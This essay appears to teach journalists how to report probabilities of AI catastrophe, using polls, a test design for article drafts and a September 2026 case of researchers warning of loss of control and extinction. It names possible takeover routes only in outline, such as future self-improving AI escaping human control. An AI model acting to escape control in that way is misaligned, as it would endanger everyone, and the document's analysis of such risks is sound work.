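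| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned |
| Pew, June 2026 | Does AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% both equally |

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026 that asked about AI in general. All five found more people negative than positive. This is strong evidence of the public's mood, but not of how probable people think extinction is. The mood also does not seem new. According to Pew, the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since.

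Roser left out polls that draw on panels anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question and found 3%. YouGov uses a panel that people sign up for, then selects and weights respondents to match the population. YouGov's 53% may be about right, but it deserves less confidence than a similar figure from a random sample.

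Yahoo/YouGov also reported no "not sure" answers to the question that produced the 53%, though it reported them for many of its other questions. Eileen Yam, a survey researcher, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some questions about AI when that option is offered. If a fifth had done so here, in equal proportion from both sides, the 53% would have fallen to about 42%, too few to describe as "most Americans".

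### Three measurements of one belief

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everybody. She might say she is "very" concerned, because 5% is a terrible risk of losing everyone she loves, but that extinction is "not very" likely. Asked for a percentage, she would say 5%. In a town full of people like her, one pollster would find that 100% were concerned, another that 0% thought extinction likely, and a third that the median estimate was 5%, even though nobody had changed their mind between polls.

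Concern mixes the probability of an outcome with how bad it would be and how much a person dwells on it, so questions about concern and likelihood can get different answers. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some respondents may have expected such an end without dreading it. For AI the results were almost the same, 46% for concern and 44% for likelihood.

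"Likely" is closer to a probability, but people decide for themselves how probable something must be to count as likely, and their answers depend on the time period in the question. A few days after that YouGov poll, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 9% of the public thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. YouGov's 44% came from a question that offered a vaguer answer, "somewhat likely".

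Readers' answers can be compared with the expert panel's 2% only if they estimate the probability as a percentage. The 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll can't be compared with it because it is a share of people, not a probability. But percentage estimates can depend on how the question is asked. The public's median estimate for extinction fell 600,000-fold when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format and added examples.

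Small changes in a question's verb also matter. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that a technology "will cause" the end of the human race. That question covered every technology, yet the figure is far below Quinnipiac's 73% for AI alone. The surveys differed in other ways, but Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially threaten" survival, and a threat to survival need not end it.

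Reports of polls often lose these distinctions. Roser presents Quinnipiac's 73% as the share who believe there is a risk, although someone who is "not so concerned" may well believe in a small one. Jain's title changes "likely" to "could" and uses "don't care" for people who didn't rank AI among their top two issues, though a voter can care about extinction and still rank the cost of living and health care higher. It would also be misleading to report that 73% of Americans fear rogue machines, because when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% autonomous AI agents.

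### Is the public too alarmed?

However, in the best comparison between the public and specialists, the public was less alarmed, at least about moderate harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked the public, experts and superforecasters for the chance of a major harm event by 2050, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

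Perhaps the public expects less harm because it expects less from AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the public had lower expectations than experts in the panel's first three surveys. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press, and the public gave 22%.

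Careless answers are another possible explanation. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress. That makes carelessness a less convincing explanation for the gap on progress, but they made this comparison before anyone had answered the question about harm.

This evidence doesn't show whether the public underestimates or overestimates the risk of extinction. The institute's report on the 2026 survey doesn't give the public's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. In its earlier survey, the public's answers about extinction depended too heavily on the format to settle the question. People could worry too little about accidents and still be too frightened of extinction.

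That possibility matters more to a writer than the average level of fear. A soothing article might move readers' estimates of extinction closer to the experts' but their estimates of moderate harm further away, and a frightening article might do the reverse. Any test of an article should therefore measure the two estimates separately.

### Four things to measure

A tester can check whether a reader correctly understood an article's factual claims, such as what the experts said, and how consistent the reader's estimates are with one another. This allows four measurements, though none can show whether the reader's estimate of an AI catastrophe matches the true probability, which nobody knows.

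**The spread of expert estimates.** Readers sort 100 imaginary experts into bands according to the chance each one gave. Suppose the correct answer is 35 below 1%, 45 from 1% to 10%, 15 from 10% to 50%, and 5 above 50%. To score a reply, add up the differences between the reader's numbers and the right ones, then halve the total, since every expert missing from one band turns up in another. A reader who pictures two equal camps, with 50 experts in the lowest band and 50 in the highest, scores

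(15 + 45 + 15 + 45) / 2 = 60

so she has put 60 of the 100 experts in the wrong place. Asking only for the typical answer would miss this mistake, because a reader can remember "2%" and still imagine that everyone else is at one extreme or the other.

Readers choose which event the probability was for (everybody dying, more than a tenth of humanity dying, an accident with 50 deaths, or people losing control of AI) and its deadline (2030, 2050, 2100 or no date). Someone who guesses at random gets both right one time in 16. A "not sure" option reduces guessing. The tester should count "not sure" answers as misses but report them separately, because a reader who knows she has forgotten is better off than one who is confidently wrong.

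In a coherence test, readers estimate the probability of human extinction and of a global catastrophe. If both questions have the same cause and deadline, and define extinction as everybody dying within five years, extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe. Real polls contain many answers that look incoherent. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have said both. At least about 6% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect on humanity to be mostly negative.

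Some of those people may have used "somewhat likely" for a chance of 20% or 30%, in which case they weren't contradicting themselves. A test of coherence therefore needs percentages, and it shouldn't use questions about concern. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, but 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, but feelings don't have to follow the rules of probability, and naming a cause may make the danger easier to picture.

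One test is whether readers' estimates stay stable across formats. Readers give their own estimate as a percentage and, after some unrelated questions, as "1 in X". An answer of 2% matches 1 in 50. A reader who instead answers 1 in 5,000 has lowered her estimate a hundredfold without learning anything in between. Half the readers should get the formats in the opposite order, and if a list of rare events precedes one question, it should also precede the other.

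A reader who puts extinction and global catastrophe at 50% each, in every format, passes the tests of coherence and stability without having read the article. Those tests help to decide whether readers' own estimates mean anything, while the questions about experts, event and deadline show whether readers learned what the article was meant to teach.

### A small randomised test

Suppose an editor has two equally long drafts about the expert panel's 2%, with the same facts and quotations. Version A has the headline "Experts clash over AI catastrophe", opens with one frightened and one dismissive quotation, and gives the figures near the end. Version B puts the 2%, the event and the deadline in the headline, and the spread of estimates in the first paragraph. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one version.

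Participants can't go back to the article after reading it. They give their own estimates first, then answer the questions about the spread, the event and the deadline. This order keeps the answer options about experts from influencing their own estimates. A reader passes if she gets the event and deadline right and misplaces no more than 25 of the 100 experts. The editor should set this rule before seeing any results, so that she can't choose a measure because it favours the draft she likes.

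She guesses that 40% of A's readers will pass, and decides that B is worth the extra work only if it raises this to at least 50%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of readers needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Two versions need about 770 readers in total, or about 860 recruits if one in ten drops out. If the 40% guess is wrong, the test would still need no more than 390 readers per version. But to detect a rise of five points instead of ten, the editor would need about 1,530 readers per version.

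With 385 readers each, the difference between the versions has a margin of error of about seven points. These invented results show how she might read it:

| Result | What it counts for |
|---|---|
| B is 12 points ahead (range 5 to 19) | B |
| A is 9 points ahead (range 2 to 16) | A |
| B is 4 points ahead (range −3 to 11) | Neither, since B might be no better or much better |
| B is 1 point ahead (range −6 to 8) | Neither, but a gain of ten points is unlikely, so the editor can choose the draft that reads better |
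| B is 12 points ahead, but more of its readers think extinction likelier than global catastrophe | B for what it taught about experts, and against its explanation of the two events |
| The versions tie, but B's readers are much more frightened or much calmer | Against B, which changed feelings without informing anyone |

One draft can clearly beat the other and still leave most of its readers poorly informed. If 12% of draft A's readers pass the test and 24% of draft B's do, B's pass rate is twice as high, but about three quarters of its readers still fail. Giving a third group an unrelated article before the test would show how many people can pass without reading either draft.

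Paid participants probably read more carefully than someone scrolling on a train, so the pass rates for both versions will be higher than they would be among ordinary readers. Questioning participants again a week later would be more realistic, but if only half came back, the margin of error would grow to about ten points. The sample is also too small to show reliably whether a draft works better for one political group than another. That could matter, because YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while among conservatives it has stayed at about 45%.

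An editor with no budget can check a draft by asking ten people to read it and explain the number in their own words. If four of them take a 2% chance of catastrophe to mean that 2% of experts expect one, that is enough reason to change the sentence without running a randomised test.

### What if the experts are wrong?

The obvious objection is that a reader can match expert opinion perfectly and still be wrong. Karanam, a member of the University College London survey team, writes that the value of respondents' views lay "not in their predictive power" but in showing how influential people perceive the risks. Researchers' forecasts can be far off, as their forecast about famous mathematical problems was.

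This objection can be partly answered, because readers can pass the test without agreeing with the experts. A reader passes if she says, "The typical expert said 2%, but I think it's 20% because they keep underestimating AI." She can also call the whole exercise guesswork, as long as she reports the 2% correctly. An article that leaves people thinking that most experts expect extinction has misinformed them about the experts, whatever happens later.

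The test can also ask whether the 2% came from past cases, a tested theory or personal judgement, to check whether readers know how weak the evidence is. Readers can't judge this from the spread of the panel's answers. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between forecasters made up only about half of the total variation across the panel's early questions about quantities. The other half was each forecaster's own uncertainty, so the forecasters could have all agreed and still been very unsure.

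The rest of the objection stands. If the experts are all wrong in the same direction, an article that accurately reports their view will still get full marks. Checking their other forecasts helps only indirectly. By the end of 2030, for example, we should know whether AI assists with closer to 18% of American work hours, as the experts predicted, or 10%, as the public did. That will show which group readers should have believed about work hours, but it will be much less help in deciding which to believe about a catastrophe.

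## A worked case: the extinction warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, several well-placed researchers warned within two days of each other that AI might kill most or all of humanity. Few newsrooms would have had time that week to test a draft on 770 readers.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI for three years. Pretraining is the stage in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) quotes much of his thread. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives who sound measured in the press are frightened in private. He was hopeful that companies could coordinate, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making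 models more capable.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI behave as intended), replied that night that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Red Hot Cyber reported that he wrote in a later post that current models posed little immediate risk and that he feared future systems produced by AI improving itself. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which covers more outcomes than Hubinger's estimate.

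On Wednesday Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these numbers expressed his beliefs rather than the results of a precise model. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence for good if developers build it without better alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" if that happens.

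Christiano's 15% comes to about 5.3% a year at a constant yearly rate, five times the rate implied by a 10% chance over ten years. But Christiano was estimating the chance of losing control and Hubinger the chance that everyone dies, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean Christiano is more worried.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Lichtenberg thinks the public was more willing to listen this time because many people had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true and false claims equally well, so the number of views isn't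 evidence of whether Coxon was right.

Some critics suspected a marketing stunt. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive less likely in his case. Hubinger still worked for a company weeks away from a stock market listing.

Coxon offered testimony about what his colleagues believe, but no new evidence about what AI will do. Later in the same thread, he weakened his claim about "the people building AI" by writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Fortune (2026) reported that "some" people working on AI held the belief. That is easier to defend than Coxon's wording, but a reporter who narrows a claim should tell readers that the speaker made a broader one.

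### What the coverage did to the claims

The word "decade" caused confusion because Coxon meant the current decade, while Hubinger meant the ten years to September 2036. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly, but a few lines later she described his estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so her figure is more than double what his estimate implies. She was right that nobody had measured the number, but an article about distrusting such figures still has to report them accurately.

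*Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) gave the right year but attributed the forecast to the wrong person, since Hubinger, who made it, hadn't quit. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* took only one extra sentence to explain that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's warning.

In an explainer, Axios wrote that the researchers acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction within ten years. That phrase is as vague as "could", and a reader might easily miss how alarming Hubinger's estimate was. Axios did say that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. It also gave some idea of the disagreement, from Yann LeCun, who thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, to Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.99%. But it didn't include a survey median to show where most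 researchers stand.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) introduced Christiano properly and quoted him on irreversible loss of control, but its headline obscured which event he was warning about. A reader who sees the headline will probably believe that he had endorsed Coxon's warning of extinction by 2030. Christiano's own worst case was that most people could die, and only if two other things happened first. The headline also mentions only the pioneers who agree, though others don't.

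The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* handled Hubinger's number best. It described the number as a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement, and noted that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. Its one mistake was reporting that Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan, when Hubinger had written "not clearly on track".

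### Marcus and the television interview

On Wednesday evening Coxon spoke to Anderson Cooper on CNN. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summed up the interview by telling readers they needn't worry about AI wiping out the world "yet". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took from it that humans might not be here in five years. Both summaries can be fair, because Coxon was afraid of what AI might become, not of the models people use now.

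Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon's experience at both companies lets him describe what people there think, but doesn't make him an expert on how a war between humans and machines would go. Marcus also defended Coxon against false claims about his career. His main objection is that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent system could kill every last human, even if it wanted to take over.

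This is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than other disasters. It is a weaker answer to Christiano's warning about loss of control, which doesn't require everyone to die. Marcus's title also goes further than his argument. Coxon said AI "could" kill everyone by 2030, and the lack of a convincing route makes that improbable without ruling it out. A reader will probably conclude from the title that the danger is imaginary, although Marcus writes that AI carries many real risks. He gave no probability, so we can't tell how far his view is from the typical expert's.

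### Judging the aircraft comparison

Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company still didn't know how to make them safe.

The comparison is strong as an argument about how much danger people should accept. Hubinger's job is roughly similar, and he is also concerned about a later model rather than the one in service. In some respects the comparison understates the problem, because a crash kills a few hundred people and a nervous passenger can stay at home, whereas human extinction would kill everyone and nobody could opt out.

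The plane comparison is a poor guide to how likely the catastrophe is. A Boeing engineer would base her estimate on test flights and decades of accident records, and Hubinger has no comparable evidence. Passengers also tend to think about the risk of a single flight, while Hubinger's figure is for one event over ten years. If each flight had a 10% chance of crashing, someone who planned 50 flights would have a 99.5% chance of being in a crash.

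The comparison also makes the remedy look too simple. An airline can ground a new aircraft and keep using the old one. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic keep building AI because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so one company's refusal to build might not remove the danger. That strengthens the case for an agreement between companies or governments, but the passenger's instinct to get off the plane doesn't help anyone design such an agreement.

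An opinion writer could use the comparison if they added in the next sentence that Hubinger has no test flights or accident records to go on. It is better left out of a short news report, because readers may remember the plane and forget the qualification.

### Harford's objection

Harford asks what people are trying to achieve when they exchange p(doom) figures. A prediction can help someone make a decision, but it can also be small talk or a bid for attention. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They didn't think enough about whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't have saved them from a bad strategy.

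Hubinger's 10% has the same limitation. A government can't use it to decide whether to guard laboratories against terrorists or to restrict AI systems that design their successors. Harford's readers should come away understanding this. They also learn that AI forecasts are very low for 2030, but not why some informed people give much higher figures.

His criticism applies mainly to numbers that people quote without following up. Coxon's "could" fits almost any probability. Hubinger's number at least shows that he disagrees sharply with most forecasters, and a reporter can then ask him why.

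### Filling in the five questions

| Question | Answer for Hubinger's claim | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which event? | AI kills all humans | Nothing important |
| By what date? | About September 2036 | Nothing important |
| On what condition? | He stated none | Whether he expects governments to intervene |
| From what cause? | Mainly future AI that improves itself | How it would kill people, and whether he counts deliberate misuse |
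| Whose probability? | His own | How many colleagues would give a similar figure |

Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, but he used "I" when he gave the percentage. His figure, "more than 10%", is also a minimum. It could mean 11% or 60%, so a reporter shouldn't shorten it to "10%".

Hubinger's estimate is for a much more extreme event than the expert panel's 2% for 2050, and his deadline is 14 years earlier. Both differences should make his number smaller, yet it is at least five times as large. If we assume a constant yearly risk between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2050, the panel's median for September 2036 would be about 0.8%, and Hubinger's estimate is at least twelve times that.

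His estimate is less unusual among people who work on existential risk. The leaders who answered the February 2026 summit survey gave a median of 25%, though for a more broadly defined event and a deadline more than 60 years after his. A fair description is that his estimate is far above the typical AI expert's, but that some specialists in this danger give similar ones.

### A news paragraph

> Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said this month that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He considers today's models low-risk but fears future ones that improve themselves, and says Anthropic, which is preparing to list its shares, does not yet have a plan for controlling them. The median AI expert on a 2026 panel gave a 2% chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Nathan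 Lambert, who writes about AI and supports freely downloadable models, thinks extinction is too unlikely to discuss but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks seriously. These are personal judgements, because there are no past cases to base them on.

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| "he puts the chance" | The estimate is Hubinger's and not his employer's. |
| "within ten years" | Some readers would take "this decade" or "the next decade" to mean 2030. |
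| "more than 10%" | He gave a minimum. |
| The share listing, and Lambert's support for downloadable models | Each man has an interest that readers may want to consider. |
| "today's models low-risk" | Without it, readers may think that the chatbot on their phone is about to kill them. |
| "does not yet have a plan" | Hubinger is well placed to know this, whereas the 10% is a guess. |
| The panel's 2%, with its own event and date | Readers need a typical estimate, and they need to see that it measures something different. |
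| Lambert instead of Marcus | Lambert was answering the claim about extinction in general. Marcus was mainly answering a claim about 2030. |
| No aircraft and no view count | Neither helps readers judge the probability. |

Lambert explains his view in his newsletter, Interconnects, where he also credits Hubinger with being clear about which event he meant. Lambert gave no percentage, so the paragraph doesn't include one for him.

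### A policy-memo paragraph

The measure and its cost are invented.

> We recommend that AI companies notify the government before letting AI systems run most of their research. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10%. The median expert on a 2026 panel gave a 2% chance of AI causing the deaths of over a tenth of humanity by 2050, which implies an expected loss of at least 16 million lives. Neither figure is a measurement, so we tested the proposal with the panel's figure lowered to 0.2%. If saving a life is worth $10 million, a $1 billion scheme would break even if it reduced that risk by one part in 16,000. We cannot prove that it would reduce the risk by that much. We would end the scheme after two years if the notices had given officials nothing they could act on.

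| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| The measure comes first | A minister has to decide something, and the numbers are there to help. |
| AI systems that run research | This is the route to disaster that worries Hubinger most. |
| Both forecasts | Ministers will have heard the 10% and need to know that it is an unusually high estimate. |
| Testing at 0.2% | The recommendation shouldn't depend on the most frightening number available. |
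| One part in 16,000 | At 0.2% the expected loss is 1.6 million lives, and $1 billion is worth 100 lives at $10 million each. |
| The two-year limit | The 1976 vaccination campaign showed the need for a stopping point. |

### Two bad versions

An alarmist reporter could build this from real statements:

> Anthropic has admitted that its AI has a one in ten chance of wiping out humanity by 2030, and that it has no plan to stop it. Would you board a plane with those odds?

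The writer has presented one employee's estimate as a company's admission, moved the deadline forward by almost six years and blamed today's AI for a danger that Hubinger expects from future systems.

A falsely balanced report could be accurate in every quotation:

> Experts are divided over whether AI will kill us all. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says the threat is real. The scientist Gary Marcus says there is no need to worry.

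Readers would not know what probability either man has in mind or what anyone else thinks. Marcus had told readers not to worry about extinction within about five years, so the two men were also discussing different time frames.

### What each side could say against the finished paragraphs

Someone who fears extinction could fairly complain that the news paragraph compares Hubinger only with people who are less worried, which makes him look like a crank. The paragraph omits Christiano's 15% and the summit's 25%. The panel's median belongs there because readers need to know what a typical expert thinks, but the rest of the complaint is right. If there is room for another 25 words, the reporter should add that Christiano, a new board member at OpenAI's nonprofit, sees a 15% risk of irreversible loss of control within three years.

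A sceptic would say that printing a hunch still makes it look authoritative, and that ending the paragraph with a remark about personal judgement won't correct that. Nobody has tested whether such a remark works, and Koehler's experiments are a reason for doubt, since accurate percentages didn't cancel the effect of two opposing quotations. The best defence is that Hubinger's post already had 37 million views when Marcus reproduced it. Leaving out the number would not have made readers forget it, and the paragraph gives them the context they need. If hardly anyone had seen the post, the missing plan would have been a better story than the percentage.

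Critics could say that the memo's "one part in 16,000" makes a guess look like analysis. Almost any cheap measure passes such a test when the possible loss is so large, and the authors admit that they can't show any reduction in risk. The calculation shows only that cost is a poor reason to reject the scheme. Ministers would still need to know what officials would do when they received a notice.

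A worried reader could instead call the scheme absurdly small. If Hubinger is right, the expected loss is more than 800 million lives, and filling in a form before building the dangerous system is an inadequate response. The memo should concede this by adding: "If ministers find estimates near 10% credible, they should also consider limits on the research itself."
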